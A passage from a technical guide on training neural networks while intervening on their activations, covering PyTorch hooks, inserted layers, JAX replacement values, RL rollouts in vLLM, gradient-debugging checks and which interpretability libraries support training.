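    .insert_after(AddVector(v=v, eps=2.0)))
```

The selection leaves `model` as it was and returns an edited copy, `changed`, which is then trained. Penzai also passes a shared set of side inputs, such as token positions, to every layer, so the new layer can use them to select where the intervention applies. To evaluate without the intervention, the researcher uses the trained weights in a model without the extra layer.

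The same design works in PyTorch. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues define their own version of Qwen's transformer layer, which runs the original computation and then passes the result through a small module that adds a vector. The vector starts at zero. It is an ordinary parameter, so the optimizer can train it and PyTorch saves it with the other weights. A fixed vector can be stored as a constant instead. Wrapping a layer in a new module is quicker than rewriting its class, but it changes the names of the weights inside, which can break code that loads checkpoints or looks for layers by name.

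### Replacement values as arguments

Singh and colleagues wrote their transformer so that anyone who runs it can supply replacements for its activations. The main function, `call_with_all_aux`, returns every intermediate activation in a *pytree*, JAX's term for a nested structure of arrays. It also accepts two arguments of the same shape. `cache` holds replacement values, and `cache_mask` marks which of them to use. At each activation, the effect is that of this line:

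```python
a = jnp.where(cache_mask.a, cache.a, a)
```

The network continues with the supplied value where the mask is true and with its own computed value elsewhere. The ordinary call to the model wraps this function and returns only the final output.

In JAX, `jax.grad` takes a function that computes the loss from the weights and returns a function that computes the gradient. If the loss function computes a replacement value from the weights, JAX also differentiates through that computation, unless the researcher applies `stop_gradient`. JAX treats a replacement value that comes from outside the loss function as a constant.

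This is what makes Singh and colleagues' two-pass clamp possible. Their network sees sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", in which images A and B come with the labels 0 and 1, and the task is to label the final image. A perfect first layer would tell each position what came just before it. So in the first pass, the second layer reads "A A 0 B A" instead: the first token has no predecessor, the next three positions hold their predecessors, and the final image stays as it is. The second position now holds an A, which the final A can match. The second pass reuses this attention pattern on the original sequence, where the second position holds the label 0. In pseudocode:

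```python
def loss_fn(model, tokens, shifted, target):
    # Pass 1: layer 2 reads the ideal layer-1 output
    cache, mask = replace(layer2_input=model.embed(shifted))
    acts = model.call_with_all_aux(tokens, cache, mask)

    # Pass 2: original tokens, attention patterns from pass 1
    cache, mask = replace(layer2_input=model.embed(tokens),
                          layer2_patterns=acts.layer2_patterns)
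    logits = model(tokens, cache, mask)
    return cross_entropy(logits, target)

grads = jax.grad(loss_fn)(model, tokens, shifted, target)
```

Here `replace` stands for a helper that fills in the two structures. Both passes run inside `loss_fn`, so gradients flow through the patterns to the weights that produced them. Computing the patterns before calling `jax.grad` would have the same effect as detaching them.

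The design is less convenient for adding a vector because it replaces values, and the original activation h isn't known until the network has run. Adding εv therefore takes two passes, one to compute h and another to replace it with h + εv.

JAX can also compile the whole training step, including the replacements, into optimised machine code. On a 2018 MacBook Pro, Singh and colleagues' ordinary run over a million sequences took about 7 minutes compiled and about 330 minutes uncompiled. This nearly 50-fold speedup comes from compiling a small two-layer model and is not a comparison of JAX with PyTorch. Some clamped runs needed extra forward passes, so each step took longer, but they finished sooner overall because the clamped networks learned from fewer sequences.

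### Which design to use

| | Forward hook | Inserted layer | Replacement values as arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | A few lines on an existing model | A new module, or a model already built from separate parts | A model whose code returns and accepts its activations |
| Reach | Inputs and outputs of modules | Any point between two separate components | Every activation that the code exposes |
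| Hidden state | The hook stays attached until someone removes it | Part of the model's visible structure | None, since each call lists its replacements |

A hook's limited reach matters most for attention. Many PyTorch models compute the attention pattern and use it inside a single function. A module hook can access only the module's inputs and outputs, so it can't change the pattern directly. Fast attention code often never stores the full pattern. Head outputs are easier to change, since they usually enter a final linear layer side by side and a hook on that layer's input can edit one head's slice. In Penzai, the softmax that produces the pattern is a separate component, and a new layer can go directly after it.

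Hooks are also easy to forget, because the line that trains the model looks the same whether or not a hook is attached. A hook left over from an earlier experiment will keep changing the activations. An inserted layer, by contrast, shows up when the user prints the model. Johnson adds that hooks rely on global state, which is hard to combine with JAX's function transformations.

A hook is usually enough to change the residual stream of an existing language model. An inserted layer is better if the intervention has its own trainable weights or must be saved with the model. Passing values as arguments suits small models that the researcher writes from scratch, especially when one pass through the model supplies values for another.

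### When a separate engine generates the text

In reinforcement learning, the model typically generates several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. *TRIAGE* (2026) explains that modern systems typically generate the answers, or *rollouts*, in a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute the gradients in a separate training framework. A hook attached in the training framework has no effect in vLLM, so the original network generates the answers while the trainer updates the changed one.

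The mismatch matters because the update assumes the answers were sampled from the network it is updating. The standard correction is an *importance weight*, the probability of a token under the trainer's network divided by its probability under the network that sampled it. Suppose a steered sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer's unsteered network gives it 0.1. The token turns up five times as often as it should, and a weight of 0.2 corrects for that. If the sampler gives it 0.01 and the trainer's network gives it 0.2, the weight is 20, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Training code therefore usually caps the weights, which makes the correction inexact.

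The probability ratio in common algorithms doesn't reveal the problem. It compares the trainer's current network with the trainer's network at the start of the step, so it starts at 1 regardless of the sampler. *TRIAGE* multiplies this ratio by a second one, between the trainer and the sampler, which contains the whole error at the start of the step. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the second ratio is rarely exactly 1 even without an intervention, because the two engines use different code and numerical precision. Corrections for those small differences may not work well when an intervention is active in only one engine.

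Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, steer only the sampler, and do so on purpose. They want the model to try kinds of answers that it would rarely produce by itself. Of the eight answers to each problem, two come from the unsteered model and two from each of three steering vectors. The vectors come from differences between the activations of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, and the researchers recompute them as training goes on. vLLM adds the chosen vector at one layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer. The trainer runs without steering and multiplies each token's contribution by

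w = min(c, π(token) / π̃(token)),

where π is the unsteered model's probability, π̃ is the steered model's probability and c is the cap. Both probabilities are conditional on the text so far, so the weight corrects the choice of each token but not the fact that steering also shaped the text before it. That suits the aim, which is to learn from unusual beginnings.

A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 30.3% on six maths benchmarks when trained with this method and 25.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither version was steered at test time. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones gave 27.8%, so nearly half the gain did not depend on finding the right directions. The trainer never runs the steered network, so no gradient passes through the intervention, and steering affects the weights only by changing the training data.

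Training the changed network itself requires the intervention to be on in both engines. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) does this for trainable vectors, adding the vector in the trainer and through a hook in vLLM's forward pass. Its published command for one training method also applies token-level importance weights, with a threshold of 5, to handle the remaining differences between the engines. Using the hook makes vLLM slower. vLLM normally records its GPU operations once as a *CUDA graph* and replays them, which skips the Python code where a hook would run, so the researchers had to turn this feature off for the steered runs.

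Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM still has no built-in support for changing internal activations. Their plug-in adds it and, by default, builds the steering into the CUDA graph. Even with the plug-in, the two implementations must use the same layer, strength and token positions. For many models, vLLM passes the residual stream between layers as two tensors, which the next layer adds together. A fixed vector can be added to either tensor, but a projection, or a vector scaled to the activation's length, must be computed from their sum.

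One way to avoid the mismatch is to leave the activations unchanged, so that both engines run the same unmodified network. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Chen and colleagues use a vector only to score incorrect answers by how closely their activations resemble those of correct ones, and add that score to the learning signal. With this change alone, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model improved from 77.7% to 78.4% on GSM8K, and the Llama model from 81.8% to 84.5%.

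## Check that the intervention and its gradient are right

Most mistakes in a training-time intervention don't stop the run. The loss still falls because training still fits the weights to the data, but it may be fitting them for a different network from the one intended. In the four-weight network used earlier, the upstream weights are 2 and 1, both downstream weights are 1, the input is 1 and the target is 5. The table shows one training step with 3v added to the activation, first correctly and then with three common faults.

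| What happens | Loss | Upstream gradient | Downstream gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code adds 3v correctly | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (5, 1) |
| The hook never fires | 2 | (−2, −2) | (−4, −2) |
| The hook detaches the activation | 0.5 | None | (5, 1) |
| The backward pass recomputes the activation without the hook | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The last two faults leave the loss exactly right, so only the gradients give them away.

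### Hooks that do nothing

If the hook never fires, the run is ordinary fine-tuning, and Nadaf warns that the finished model looks just like one from a clean fine-tune. Nadaf's code therefore checks after the first optimizer step that the hooks have fired, and Nadaf rejects any run in which they haven't. The check matters most for control runs. Nadaf's random control left the model's behaviour almost unchanged, which is also what would have happened if the hook had never fired.

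One common cause is a name that matches no layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) describes hookbox, a system that attaches hooks to every module whose name or type fits a given rule. Suppose the rule specifies `layer.19`, but a wrapper for multi-GPU training has renamed that layer `module.layer.19`. A loop over the modules then finds no match, so it attaches no hook and raises no error. Hookbox avoids this by removing such wrappers before it looks for matching modules.

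Hooks also don't run when the model's code calls `layer.forward(x)` directly instead of `layer(x)`, because this bypasses the module's `__call__` method. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that PyTorch runs hooks as part of that method.

A hook can also run without changing anything. If the function computes a new activation but doesn't return it, PyTorch keeps the original output. It helps to log the size of the change, ‖h′ − h‖, as well as the number of calls, and to check once that the next layer's input includes the change.

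### Gradients that stop at the hook

Researchers often copy a hook from code for models that are already trained, where it runs inside a `torch.no_grad()` or `torch.inference_mode()` block. In both modes, PyTorch records no operations for the backward pass, even if their inputs require gradients. If the whole forward pass runs in such a block, `loss.backward()` fails and the mistake is obvious. If only the body of the hook runs under `no_grad`, the later layers train normally, but the weights in earlier layers get no gradient. If the body runs under `inference_mode`, training may instead stop with an error, because PyTorch can't save a tensor created in that mode for the backward pass.

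Calling `detach`, reading `.data`, or converting the activation to a NumPy array and back also stops gradients from reaching the upstream weights. Pasting in a cached activation usually has the same effect, because most caching code detaches what it stores.

The symptom shows up in the weights' `.grad` attribute. According to PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016), this is `None` until a backward pass computes a gradient. If an upstream weight's `.grad` is still `None` after the first backward pass, the loss had no path back to that weight, which is normal if the weight is frozen. A gradient of exactly zero can also be normal at the first step of LoRA training, because LoRA usually starts one of its two matrices at zero, which makes the other's gradient zero until the first update.

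A partial loss of gradient is harder to spot. If the hook detaches the activation only at the tokens it changes, the upstream weights still receive gradients through the other tokens, so every `.grad` looks normal. Comparing the gradient with finite differences, as described below, reveals this error.

Inference mode can also cause an error before training, if the researcher computes a steering vector in it and then tries to make the vector trainable. The forum thread *PyTorch torch.no_grad vs torch.inference_mode* shows this error with an example tensor, and the same code works with `no_grad`. Cloning the vector outside the inference-mode block solves the problem.

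### In-place edits

The line `h += eps * v` overwrites the activation, which is a problem if the backward pass needs the old values. A softmax, for example, saves its output to compute its derivative, so editing an attention pattern in place destroys values the backward pass will use.

PyTorch tracks in-place edits and raises an error in the backward pass if one has changed a saved tensor. According to its documentation, the gradients are correct if no error appears, but this doesn't cover edits through `.data`, which bypass the tracking. Anomaly detection mode can help find the cause of an error by printing where in the forward pass the failing operation came from, though it slows the program down. The documentation discourages in-place edits in most cases because they rarely save much memory.

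A correct gradient does not guarantee that the network computed what the researcher intended. In many transformers, a layer passes the residual stream to a normalisation step and later adds the attention heads' output to the same stream. A hook that returns a new input for the normalisation step changes only the attention heads' input. If the hook instead overwrites the existing input in place, it also changes the residual stream, because the two are the same tensor. PyTorch then computes the correct gradient for a different intervention from the one the researcher intended.

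### Padding and evaluation

Changing padding tokens is often harmless, because the attention mask keeps real tokens from attending to them and the loss excludes them. But if the hook computes something across positions, such as an average activation norm that sets the intervention's strength, a text's loss will depend on how much padding its row contains. The hook can also change the wrong tokens, for instance if its mask is written for padding at the end and the tokenizer puts padding at the start. A simple test is to compute the loss for a short text alone, then compute that text's loss again in a batch with a longer one. The two values should agree up to rounding.

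If a hook stays on during evaluation, the results reflect the changed network instead of the trained weights on their own. Nadaf removes the hooks before generating any test answers. Loading the saved weights in a new process is safer still, because PyTorch doesn't save hooks with the weights.

The opposite mistake is to turn the hook off for a validation run during training and never turn it back on. The rest of training is then ordinary fine-tuning. Checking only the first step misses this, but counting the hook's changes to the activations throughout the run catches it. A Python context manager can prevent the mistake by restoring the previous setting when the block ends, even after an error.

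### Activation checkpointing

PyTorch normally keeps every tensor the backward pass will need. *Activation checkpointing* reduces memory use by keeping only the inputs to a segment of the model, such as one layer. (It is unrelated to saved checkpoints of the weights.) When the backward pass reaches the segment, PyTorch runs it again, and hooks inside it can fire again too.

A hook that only reads activations will count the same data twice if it fires again during the recomputation. Hookbox marks the recomputation with a flag, and its hooks return the layer's output unchanged while the flag is set. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a library for tracing a model's outputs to training examples, instead detects a recomputed pass by checking whether a backward pass is already in progress.

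A hook that changes activations must also run during the recomputation. Suppose one segment contains the whole four-weight network and the loss lies outside it. In the forward pass, the hook adds 3v, so h′ is (5, 1), the output is 6 and the error is 1. The downstream gradient is the error times h′, but PyTorch has discarded h′ and has to recompute it. If the code has already removed the hook, the recomputed activation is (2, 1), so the downstream gradient is (2, 1) instead of (5, 1). This gradient is wrong for both networks, because it combines the changed network's error with the original network's activation.

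PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* (2025) warns that if the rerun of the forward pass differs from the original, for example because of a global variable, the result can be an error or "silently incorrect gradients". By default, PyTorch compares only the shapes, data types and devices of the recomputed tensors, and these stay the same if the rerun leaves out an added vector. PyTorch is more likely to detect a missing projection, because the projection's matrix products save tensors of their own.

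The training loop in the previous section keeps the hook on until `loss.backward()` has finished. This works when each forward pass has its own backward pass. But if the loss combines a steered pass and an unsteered one, a single backward pass recomputes both, using the hook's global settings from the last forward pass. Passing the strength and the position mask to the checkpointed function as arguments avoids this, because PyTorch saves the arguments and reuses them when it recomputes.

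A random intervention needs the same noise in the forward pass and the rerun. By default, PyTorch saves the state of its random number generators and restores it for the rerun, so a hook that draws noise with `torch.randn` normally gets the same values. This fails if the user sets `preserve_rng_state=False`, if the noise comes from NumPy or a separate generator object, or if the segment moves tensors to a device that its inputs didn't use. If the noise on the first entry is 3 in the forward pass and −1 in the rerun, the downstream gradient is (1, 1) instead of (5, 1).

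*Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) tests this with random rounding in PyTorch 2.14. When the random state was restored, the recorded values matched those without checkpointing to the last bit. When it was not restored, the effect depended on where the checkpointed segment ended. If the segment includes the loss, PyTorch also recomputes the error from the new noise. In the four-weight network, noise of −1 gives an output of 2 and an error of −3, so both gradients are (−3, −3). These gradients are correct for the second draw of noise, but the logged loss came from the first.

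PyTorch also has an older, *reentrant* version of checkpointing, which can mislead anyone testing an intervention. It runs the forward pass under `no_grad`, so a hook that checks whether PyTorch is recording gradients will wrongly report a problem. It fails if the segment contains detached tensors, which many stop-gradient constructions create. If none of the segment's inputs requires a gradient, the weights inside it get no gradients. This can happen in LoRA fine-tuning, where the first layer's input comes from frozen embeddings.

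PyTorch recommends the newer version, `use_reentrant=False`, which avoids these problems. It stops the rerun as soon as it has recomputed the tensors it needs, so a hook at the very end of a segment may fire only once. Counting only forward passes gives a reliable total. You can test the whole setup by comparing the gradients for one batch with checkpointing on and off, using a nonzero strength and the same random seed.

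### Training on several GPUs

In data-parallel training, each GPU runs a full copy of the model on its own part of the batch, and the GPUs average their gradients, so every copy needs the hook. If two GPUs process the same example in the four-weight network and only one adds 3v, their upstream gradients are (1, 1) and (−2, −2). The average, (−0.5, −0.5), is not the correct gradient for the network with or without the intervention.

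PyTorch's data-parallel wrapper, DDP, needs a gradient for every trainable weight. A clamp can leave some weights with no path to the loss, and training then stops at the next forward pass. The forum thread *RuntimeError* quotes the error message, which mentions "parameters that were not used in producing loss" and suggests setting `find_unused_parameters=True`. If the clamp stays on for the whole run, freezing those weights before wrapping the model is simpler. An accidental `detach` causes the same error, so it helps to check which weights are unused before changing the setting.

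Other methods split the model itself across GPUs, and a hook may then receive only part of an activation. Pettyjohn and colleagues gather the parts before reading them. A fixed vector can be added in pieces, as long as each GPU adds its own slice, but a projection needs the whole activation. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the activation has a component of 2 along v, and removing it gives (0.8, −0.6). If each GPU holds one entry and projects it separately, the result is (1.28, 0.36), which still has a component of 1.056 along v. To fix this, the GPUs must first add up their parts of v · h, using an operation that PyTorch can differentiate. A hook may also receive a partial sum that the GPUs have yet to combine, in which case adding v on each of four GPUs adds 4v to the total.

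Gradient checks also need adjusting for multi-GPU training. Liu and colleagues note that in DDP, hooks on the weights' gradients run before the GPUs average those gradients, so each hook receives only the gradient from its own GPU's batch. In FSDP, which splits the stored weights across GPUs, those hooks don't run at all, so a gradient log can be empty even though training is working.

### Weights that move with a gradient of zero

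A weight can keep moving after a clamp cuts off its gradient. Adam updates a running average of past gradients, m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)γ, where γ is the current gradient, and moves the weight according to m. When γ becomes zero, m shrinks by a factor of β₁ at each step. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, after a long run of steady gradients, the next steps are about 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 times the normal size. In total, the weight moves about nine normal steps' distance after the clamp begins.

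Weight decay shrinks weights towards zero at each step, even without any gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, the AdamW optimizer multiplies a weight by 0.99999 at every step, which shrinks it by about 10% over 10,000 steps.

Whether this happens in PyTorch depends on how the code implements the clamp. PyTorch's optimizers skip any weight whose gradient is `None`. If the hook returns a constant, the weights behind the clamp can have a gradient of `None`. If the hook uses `torch.where` to choose between the original and the constant, those weights receive a tensor of zeros and the optimizer updates them as usual. JAX also returns zeros. Excluding the weights from the optimizer keeps them fixed.

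### A sequence of tests

These tests are easiest on a small copy of the model with one fixed batch, dropout off and high numerical precision. The first test is to count how many times the hooks fire and compare the total with the exact number expected, which is a better check than seeing whether they fired at all. With hooks on three layers and eight forward passes per optimizer step, each GPU should record 24 firings per step. For a projection, the changed activation should also have almost no component left in the subspace. Nadaf does the projection arithmetic in higher precision than the rest of the fine-tuning, where rounding is coarser.

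The next check compares a run at zero strength with ordinary training from the same seed. It should cover the gradients and several updates, not only the first loss. *ATTUNE* (2026), a paper on a system for speeding up language-model training, reports that faults acting only through the optimizer's update leave the first loss unchanged. Its legitimate variations shifted that loss by at most 0.03%, so a larger difference at zero strength is worth investigating. An accidental `detach` fails this test even though the added vector is zero, because the upstream gradients disappear. A hook that never fires would pass, so the count comes first.

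Because a clamp has no strength to set to zero, the researcher can test it by clamping the activation to the value it already has. The loss and the downstream gradients should then match those in ordinary training, but no gradient passes through the clamped value.

The next check is to turn the intervention on and list which weights receive a gradient. If the intervention adds a vector, every trainable group of weights should still receive one. If it clamps a single head's attention pattern, only that head's query and key weights should stop receiving gradients.

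*Finite differences* show whether the gradients also have the right values. The method is to change a weight slightly and divide the change in the loss by the change in the weight. With 3v added to the four-weight network, raising the first upstream weight from 2 to 2.01 raises the output from 6 to 6.01 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.51005. The slope is 0.01005 / 0.01 = 1.005, close to the computed gradient of 1. Lowering the weight to 1.99 instead gives a loss of 0.49005, and the slope between 1.99 and 2.01 is exactly 1.

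With the projection that removes v, the same change leaves the output at 1 and the loss at 8, so the measured slope is 0. A straight-through implementation computes a gradient of −4, so comparing the two detects it. The test should also include downstream weights. In the example where the recomputation omits the hook, the upstream gradients are correct, but the first downstream weight has a measured slope of 5 and a computed gradient of 2.

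Testing every weight in a language model this way would take too long. Instead, one can move a whole group of weights along a random direction u and compare the measured slope with the dot product of the gradient and u:

```python
def compare(params, loss_fn, step=1e-5):
    grads = torch.autograd.grad(
        loss_fn(), params, materialize_grads=True)
    u = [torch.randn_like(p) for p in params]
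    computed = sum((g * d).sum() for g, d in zip(grads, u))

    def loss_at(s):
        with torch.no_grad():
            for p, d in zip(params, u):
                p.add_(d, alpha=s)
            loss = loss_fn()
            for p, d in zip(params, u):
                p.sub_(d, alpha=s)
        return loss

    measured = (loss_at(step) - loss_at(-step)) / (2 * step)
    return computed, measured
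```

Running the finite-difference test separately on the upstream and downstream weights helps locate an error. PyTorch's `gradcheck` also uses finite differences and is convenient for testing the intervention's formula on a small tensor. Both tests need enough numerical precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, stores numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of 1/32, so an output of 6.01 would round to 6 and the slope would appear to be zero.

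A deliberate stop-gradient fails the plain test because changing a weight also changes the value that the backward pass treats as constant. Saving that value from the original run and reusing it in both perturbed runs fixes this. For the straight-through projection, the saved value is the correction, (−2, 0). With the correction fixed, raising the first weight by 0.01 gives an output of 1.01 and a slope of about −4, which matches the intended gradient.

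Once the code passes these tests, a *matched random control* shows whether the chosen direction matters. The control replaces an added vector with a random vector of the same length, or a projection's subspace with a random subspace of the same rank. Nadaf generates the random subspace from Gaussian random numbers and uses it with the same hooks, layers and training loop.

Nadaf also acknowledges two weaknesses of this control. First, all three training runs used the same random subspace, so they show variation between runs but not between subspaces. Using several random subspaces would address this. Second, a random four-dimensional subspace holds only about 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, whereas the chosen subspace holds much more, so part of the difference between the two could come from how much of the activation each projection removes. A control that removes an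 equal share would address this.

A final check is to evaluate the model with the intervention on and off, both before and after training. In the four-weight network, the outputs before training should be 6 and 3. If a real model gives exactly the same results with the intervention on and off, the switch is probably not working.

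## Which tools support it, and why most stop at inference

In April 2024, Singh and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether TransformerLens, nnsight or pyvene could change activations during training with correct gradients. The pyvene paper had already described a way to do it. For most other tools, users still have to study the design to work out whether this is possible, because the documentation mostly covers *inference* (running a model that has finished training).

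"Support" can mean several things, so it helps to ask four questions of each tool:

1. Do gradients flow through a changed activation?
2. Can the intervention itself be trainable while the model stays frozen?
3. Can the model's own weights train while the intervention is active?
4. Does this work in the software people ordinarily use to train large models?

### Gradients through a changed activation

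Most interpretability libraries are built on PyTorch hooks, as Poupart notes in *TDHook* (2025), which presents a library of that name. PyTorch therefore computes the gradients, which flow through a changed activation unless the library stops them, for example by detaching a stored value.

The documentation of graphpatch 0.2.3, a library for replacing activations, states that its changes are compatible with automatic differentiation. Software built on TransformerLens, which gives researchers a common interface to many language models, provides good evidence that the same is true there. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that loads its models through TransformerLens 2.18. CircuitKIT's recommended method for finding important components moves an activation in steps from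 its value on one prompt to its value on a contrasting prompt, and computes a gradient at each step. If the two values are 0 and 2 and there are four steps, it computes gradients at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. At least three of those are values the network would not have computed by itself, so the backward pass has to work at changed activations.

nnsight lets researchers write changes to activations as ordinary Python inside a block of code. The package page for version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight*, lists changing activations and computing gradients with respect to intermediate values as two separate features. Nothing in the design suggests that they conflict. Poupart likewise describes TDHook's interventions as applying during a forward pass "and a potential backward pass". In Penzai, the JAX library that inserts interventions as layers, JAX differentiates an inserted layer like any other.

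The exception is vLLM Hook, the plug-in for the vLLM inference engine. Version 1, which Ko and colleagues released in November 2026, can record hidden states and attention queries and keys, and can steer the model. It does this while the model generates text, when there is no backward pass to compute gradients.

### Training the intervention

pyvene's paper demonstrates a trainable intervention at a realistic size. In one case study, *pyvene* looks for the place where Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, represents gender. The prompts follow the pattern "John walked because he", with 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. At each layer and token position, the library trains an intervention that swaps a single direction of the residual stream between two prompts, so that a sentence about Sarah should continue with "he" if the swapped value came from John. The language model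 stays frozen. The trained interventions pointed to a few layers and positions, whereas a linear classifier could read gender off almost everywhere, including in places that had no effect on the pronoun.

graphpatch's documentation includes a short loop that starts with a vector of zeros, adds it at a chosen point and optimizes it with Adam. (The loop never clears the gradient between steps, so anyone who copies it should add `optimizer.zero_grad()`.) Penzai's *lora from scratch* inserts LoRA adapters into a copy of a model, with the new parameters kept apart from the frozen matrices. And one of CircuitKIT's methods learns a soft mask over a model's components by gradient descent, for 1,000 epochs by default. The mask scales activations, so this is a trained intervention on a TransformerLens model, even though Seth and colleagues use it to find circuits and not to change behaviour.

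### Training the model's own weights

pyvene supports training with interventions better than the other tools do. A section of the *pyvene* paper explains how to train a model together with an intervention. It is intended for *interchange intervention training*, which teaches a network to respond in a prescribed way when an activation from another input replaces its own. The user wraps the model and calls `enable_model_gradients()`.

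Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, gives a runnable version for GPT-2. The code runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", pastes one activation from that run into a run on "The capital of Spain is", and calls `backward()` on the result. According to a comment in the code, this puts gradients on the model's weights. The wrapper counts 124,439,808 parameters, which is every parameter in GPT-2.

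The example isn't a full training run, because it has no optimizer step and its "loss" is just the sum of the final hidden states. It also doesn't test whether gradients flow back through the Italy run as well as the Spain run, so a user for whom this matters should check with finite differences.

Its printed output also shows a problem to watch for. Wu prints the difference between the changed and unchanged runs at all five tokens. The first three rows should be zero, because the change was at the fourth token and a token in GPT-2 can't influence earlier ones, but they aren't. This is probably because switching on gradients also put the model in training mode, which activates dropout (the random zeroing of some values), so the two runs differ by more than the intervention.

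Training the weights should be possible with TransformerLens, nnsight, graphpatch, TDHook and Penzai, because a wrapped or edited model still has ordinary parameters that an optimizer can update. But an intervention can prevent some of those updates even when the library works correctly. For example, NDIF demonstrates nnsight on a network of two linear layers by setting the first layer's output to zero. If someone trained the network with this intervention, the first layer would get no gradient, because its output no longer affects the result. The second layer's weight matrix would get none either, because its input is zero. Only the second layer's two bias terms could change.

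### Fitting into an ordinary trainer

A standard training program passes each batch to the model, reads a loss from the output, and handles the backward pass, the optimizer and the division of work between GPUs. A hook on a module inside the model works easily with such a program, because the program calls the model as usual.

Several libraries change that call. A pyvene model takes a base input, one or more source inputs and a description of where to intervene, and returns two sets of outputs, so a trainer that expects one input and one loss needs adapting. In nnsight, the changes go inside a tracing block around the model call, so a trainer that makes its own call outside such a block would train the unchanged network. Reading the gradient of an intermediate value requires a second block around the backward pass, according to NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, and a standard trainer has no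 place to add one. Code inside the tracing block must also access layers in the order the model runs them, or it raises an error.

TransformerLens 2 has a different problem. It converts each model to its own uniform format, which used extra memory and scaled poorly with model size in Poupart's benchmark. Someone who trained the converted model would also have to convert the weights back before using them in other software.

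*pyvene* lists efficient multi-GPU and multi-node training as future work, and so does Poupart for TDHook. In a common reinforcement-learning library, a single object holds both an agent's networks and the loss that trains them, and TDHook can wrap that object. This feature would suit training, but Poupart uses it to study an agent after its training.

In the table, "possible" means that the tool's design allows something but the works cited above contain no example of it. The last row shows the hook from the earlier training loop for comparison.

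| Tool | Gradients through the change | Trainable intervention, frozen model | Model's own weights | Ordinary large-scale trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2.18 | Yes, in CircuitKIT | Yes, in CircuitKIT | Possible | Needs conversion to and from its format |
| nnsight 0.6.2, run locally | Possible | Possible | Possible | Needs custom code around each model call |
| nnsight on NDIF's shared models | Possible | Possible | No | No |
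| pyvene (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the backward pass | Needs an adapted trainer; efficient multi-GPU training was future work |
| TDHook (2025) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Multi-GPU training was future work |
| Penzai (2024) | Yes | Yes | Possible | Only in JAX |
| graphpatch 0.2.3 | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| vLLM Hook v1 (November 2026) | No | No | No | Only as the text generator beside a trainer |
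| Plain PyTorch hook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, with the checks described earlier |

The 2024 remark was therefore too broad if "support" means that gradients reach the model's weights through a changed activation, because pyvene had already documented that. If it means a tested way to train a language model from start to finish under an intervention, the doubt was reasonable, and pyvene's example doesn't remove it. Singh and colleagues' library did provide a way to do this, but only for small transformers, and they acknowledge that it covers fewer uses than the PyTorch tools.

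### Built for finished models

The simplest explanation for the gaps is that researchers built these tools to study models that somebody else had trained. Poupart describes TDHook's methods as post-hoc, meaning that they explain a network after it has been trained. CircuitKIT, from July 2026, still starts with a trained model, finds and evaluates a circuit in it, and then uses the result to prune, edit or fine-tune the model. Seth and colleagues explain that finding and evaluating the circuit involves working on activations through hooks, while the final stage works on weights. The user can restrict fine-tuning to chosen weights by masking gradients, but this is different from changing the activations those weights learn from.

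Singh and colleagues give practical reasons for this focus. Analysing saved checkpoints requires no training, and developers often don't disclose the training data of large models, even when they release the weights. Singh and colleagues estimate that an iteration of clamped training costs about three times as much as a measurement on a checkpoint, because it adds a backward pass. (They note that a clamped run could still be cheaper overall if it learns in far fewer iterations.)

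This history explains why examples and tests are missing. Most of the tools should still work during training, because they inherit PyTorch's gradients automatically.

Inference engines face a harder limit because the values needed for a backward pass take up a lot of memory. The 28-layer Qwen model has a residual stream of 3,584 numbers per token. Storing that stream alone after every layer for one 4,096-token text takes about 0.8 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and a backward pass needs many other values too. An engine that serves many users at once saves that memory by discarding each layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them.

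Ko and colleagues state the same trade-off explicitly: removing access that developers had while building a model can make it run much more efficiently. They want to restore some of that access so that companies can correct a deployed model by steering it instead of taking it offline to retrain it. This reason also has little to do with training.

### Values that a hook can't reach

The limited reach of hooks affects more than attention patterns. Lloyd, who wrote graphpatch, gives the example of ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model. ROME needs the result of a multiplication inside the MLP. A hook can read that result in Llama and GPT-2 because it happens to be the input of another module, but a different implementation of the layer might not have that module. Changing the result is harder than reading it, because a hook has to change it separately for every operation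 that uses it, and each of those operations has to be a module.

pyvene's access to GPT-2's attention patterns depends on a similar accident. To read the pattern in one layer, Wu attaches to the input of that layer's dropout module, since this version of GPT-2 passes the pattern through it. *Fused* attention code does the whole attention computation in one GPU operation and never calls such a module.

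Fused code saves a lot of memory by working through the attention pattern in small blocks and recomputing them in the backward pass. Each layer of the Qwen model has 28 attention heads, so the full patterns for a text of 4,096 tokens would take about 0.9 gigabytes per layer, or 26 gigabytes for the whole model. The fused operation's gradients are correct, but researchers can't change the pattern inside it. To do that, they usually switch to slower attention code that computes the pattern as a separate step, and accept shorter texts or smaller batches.

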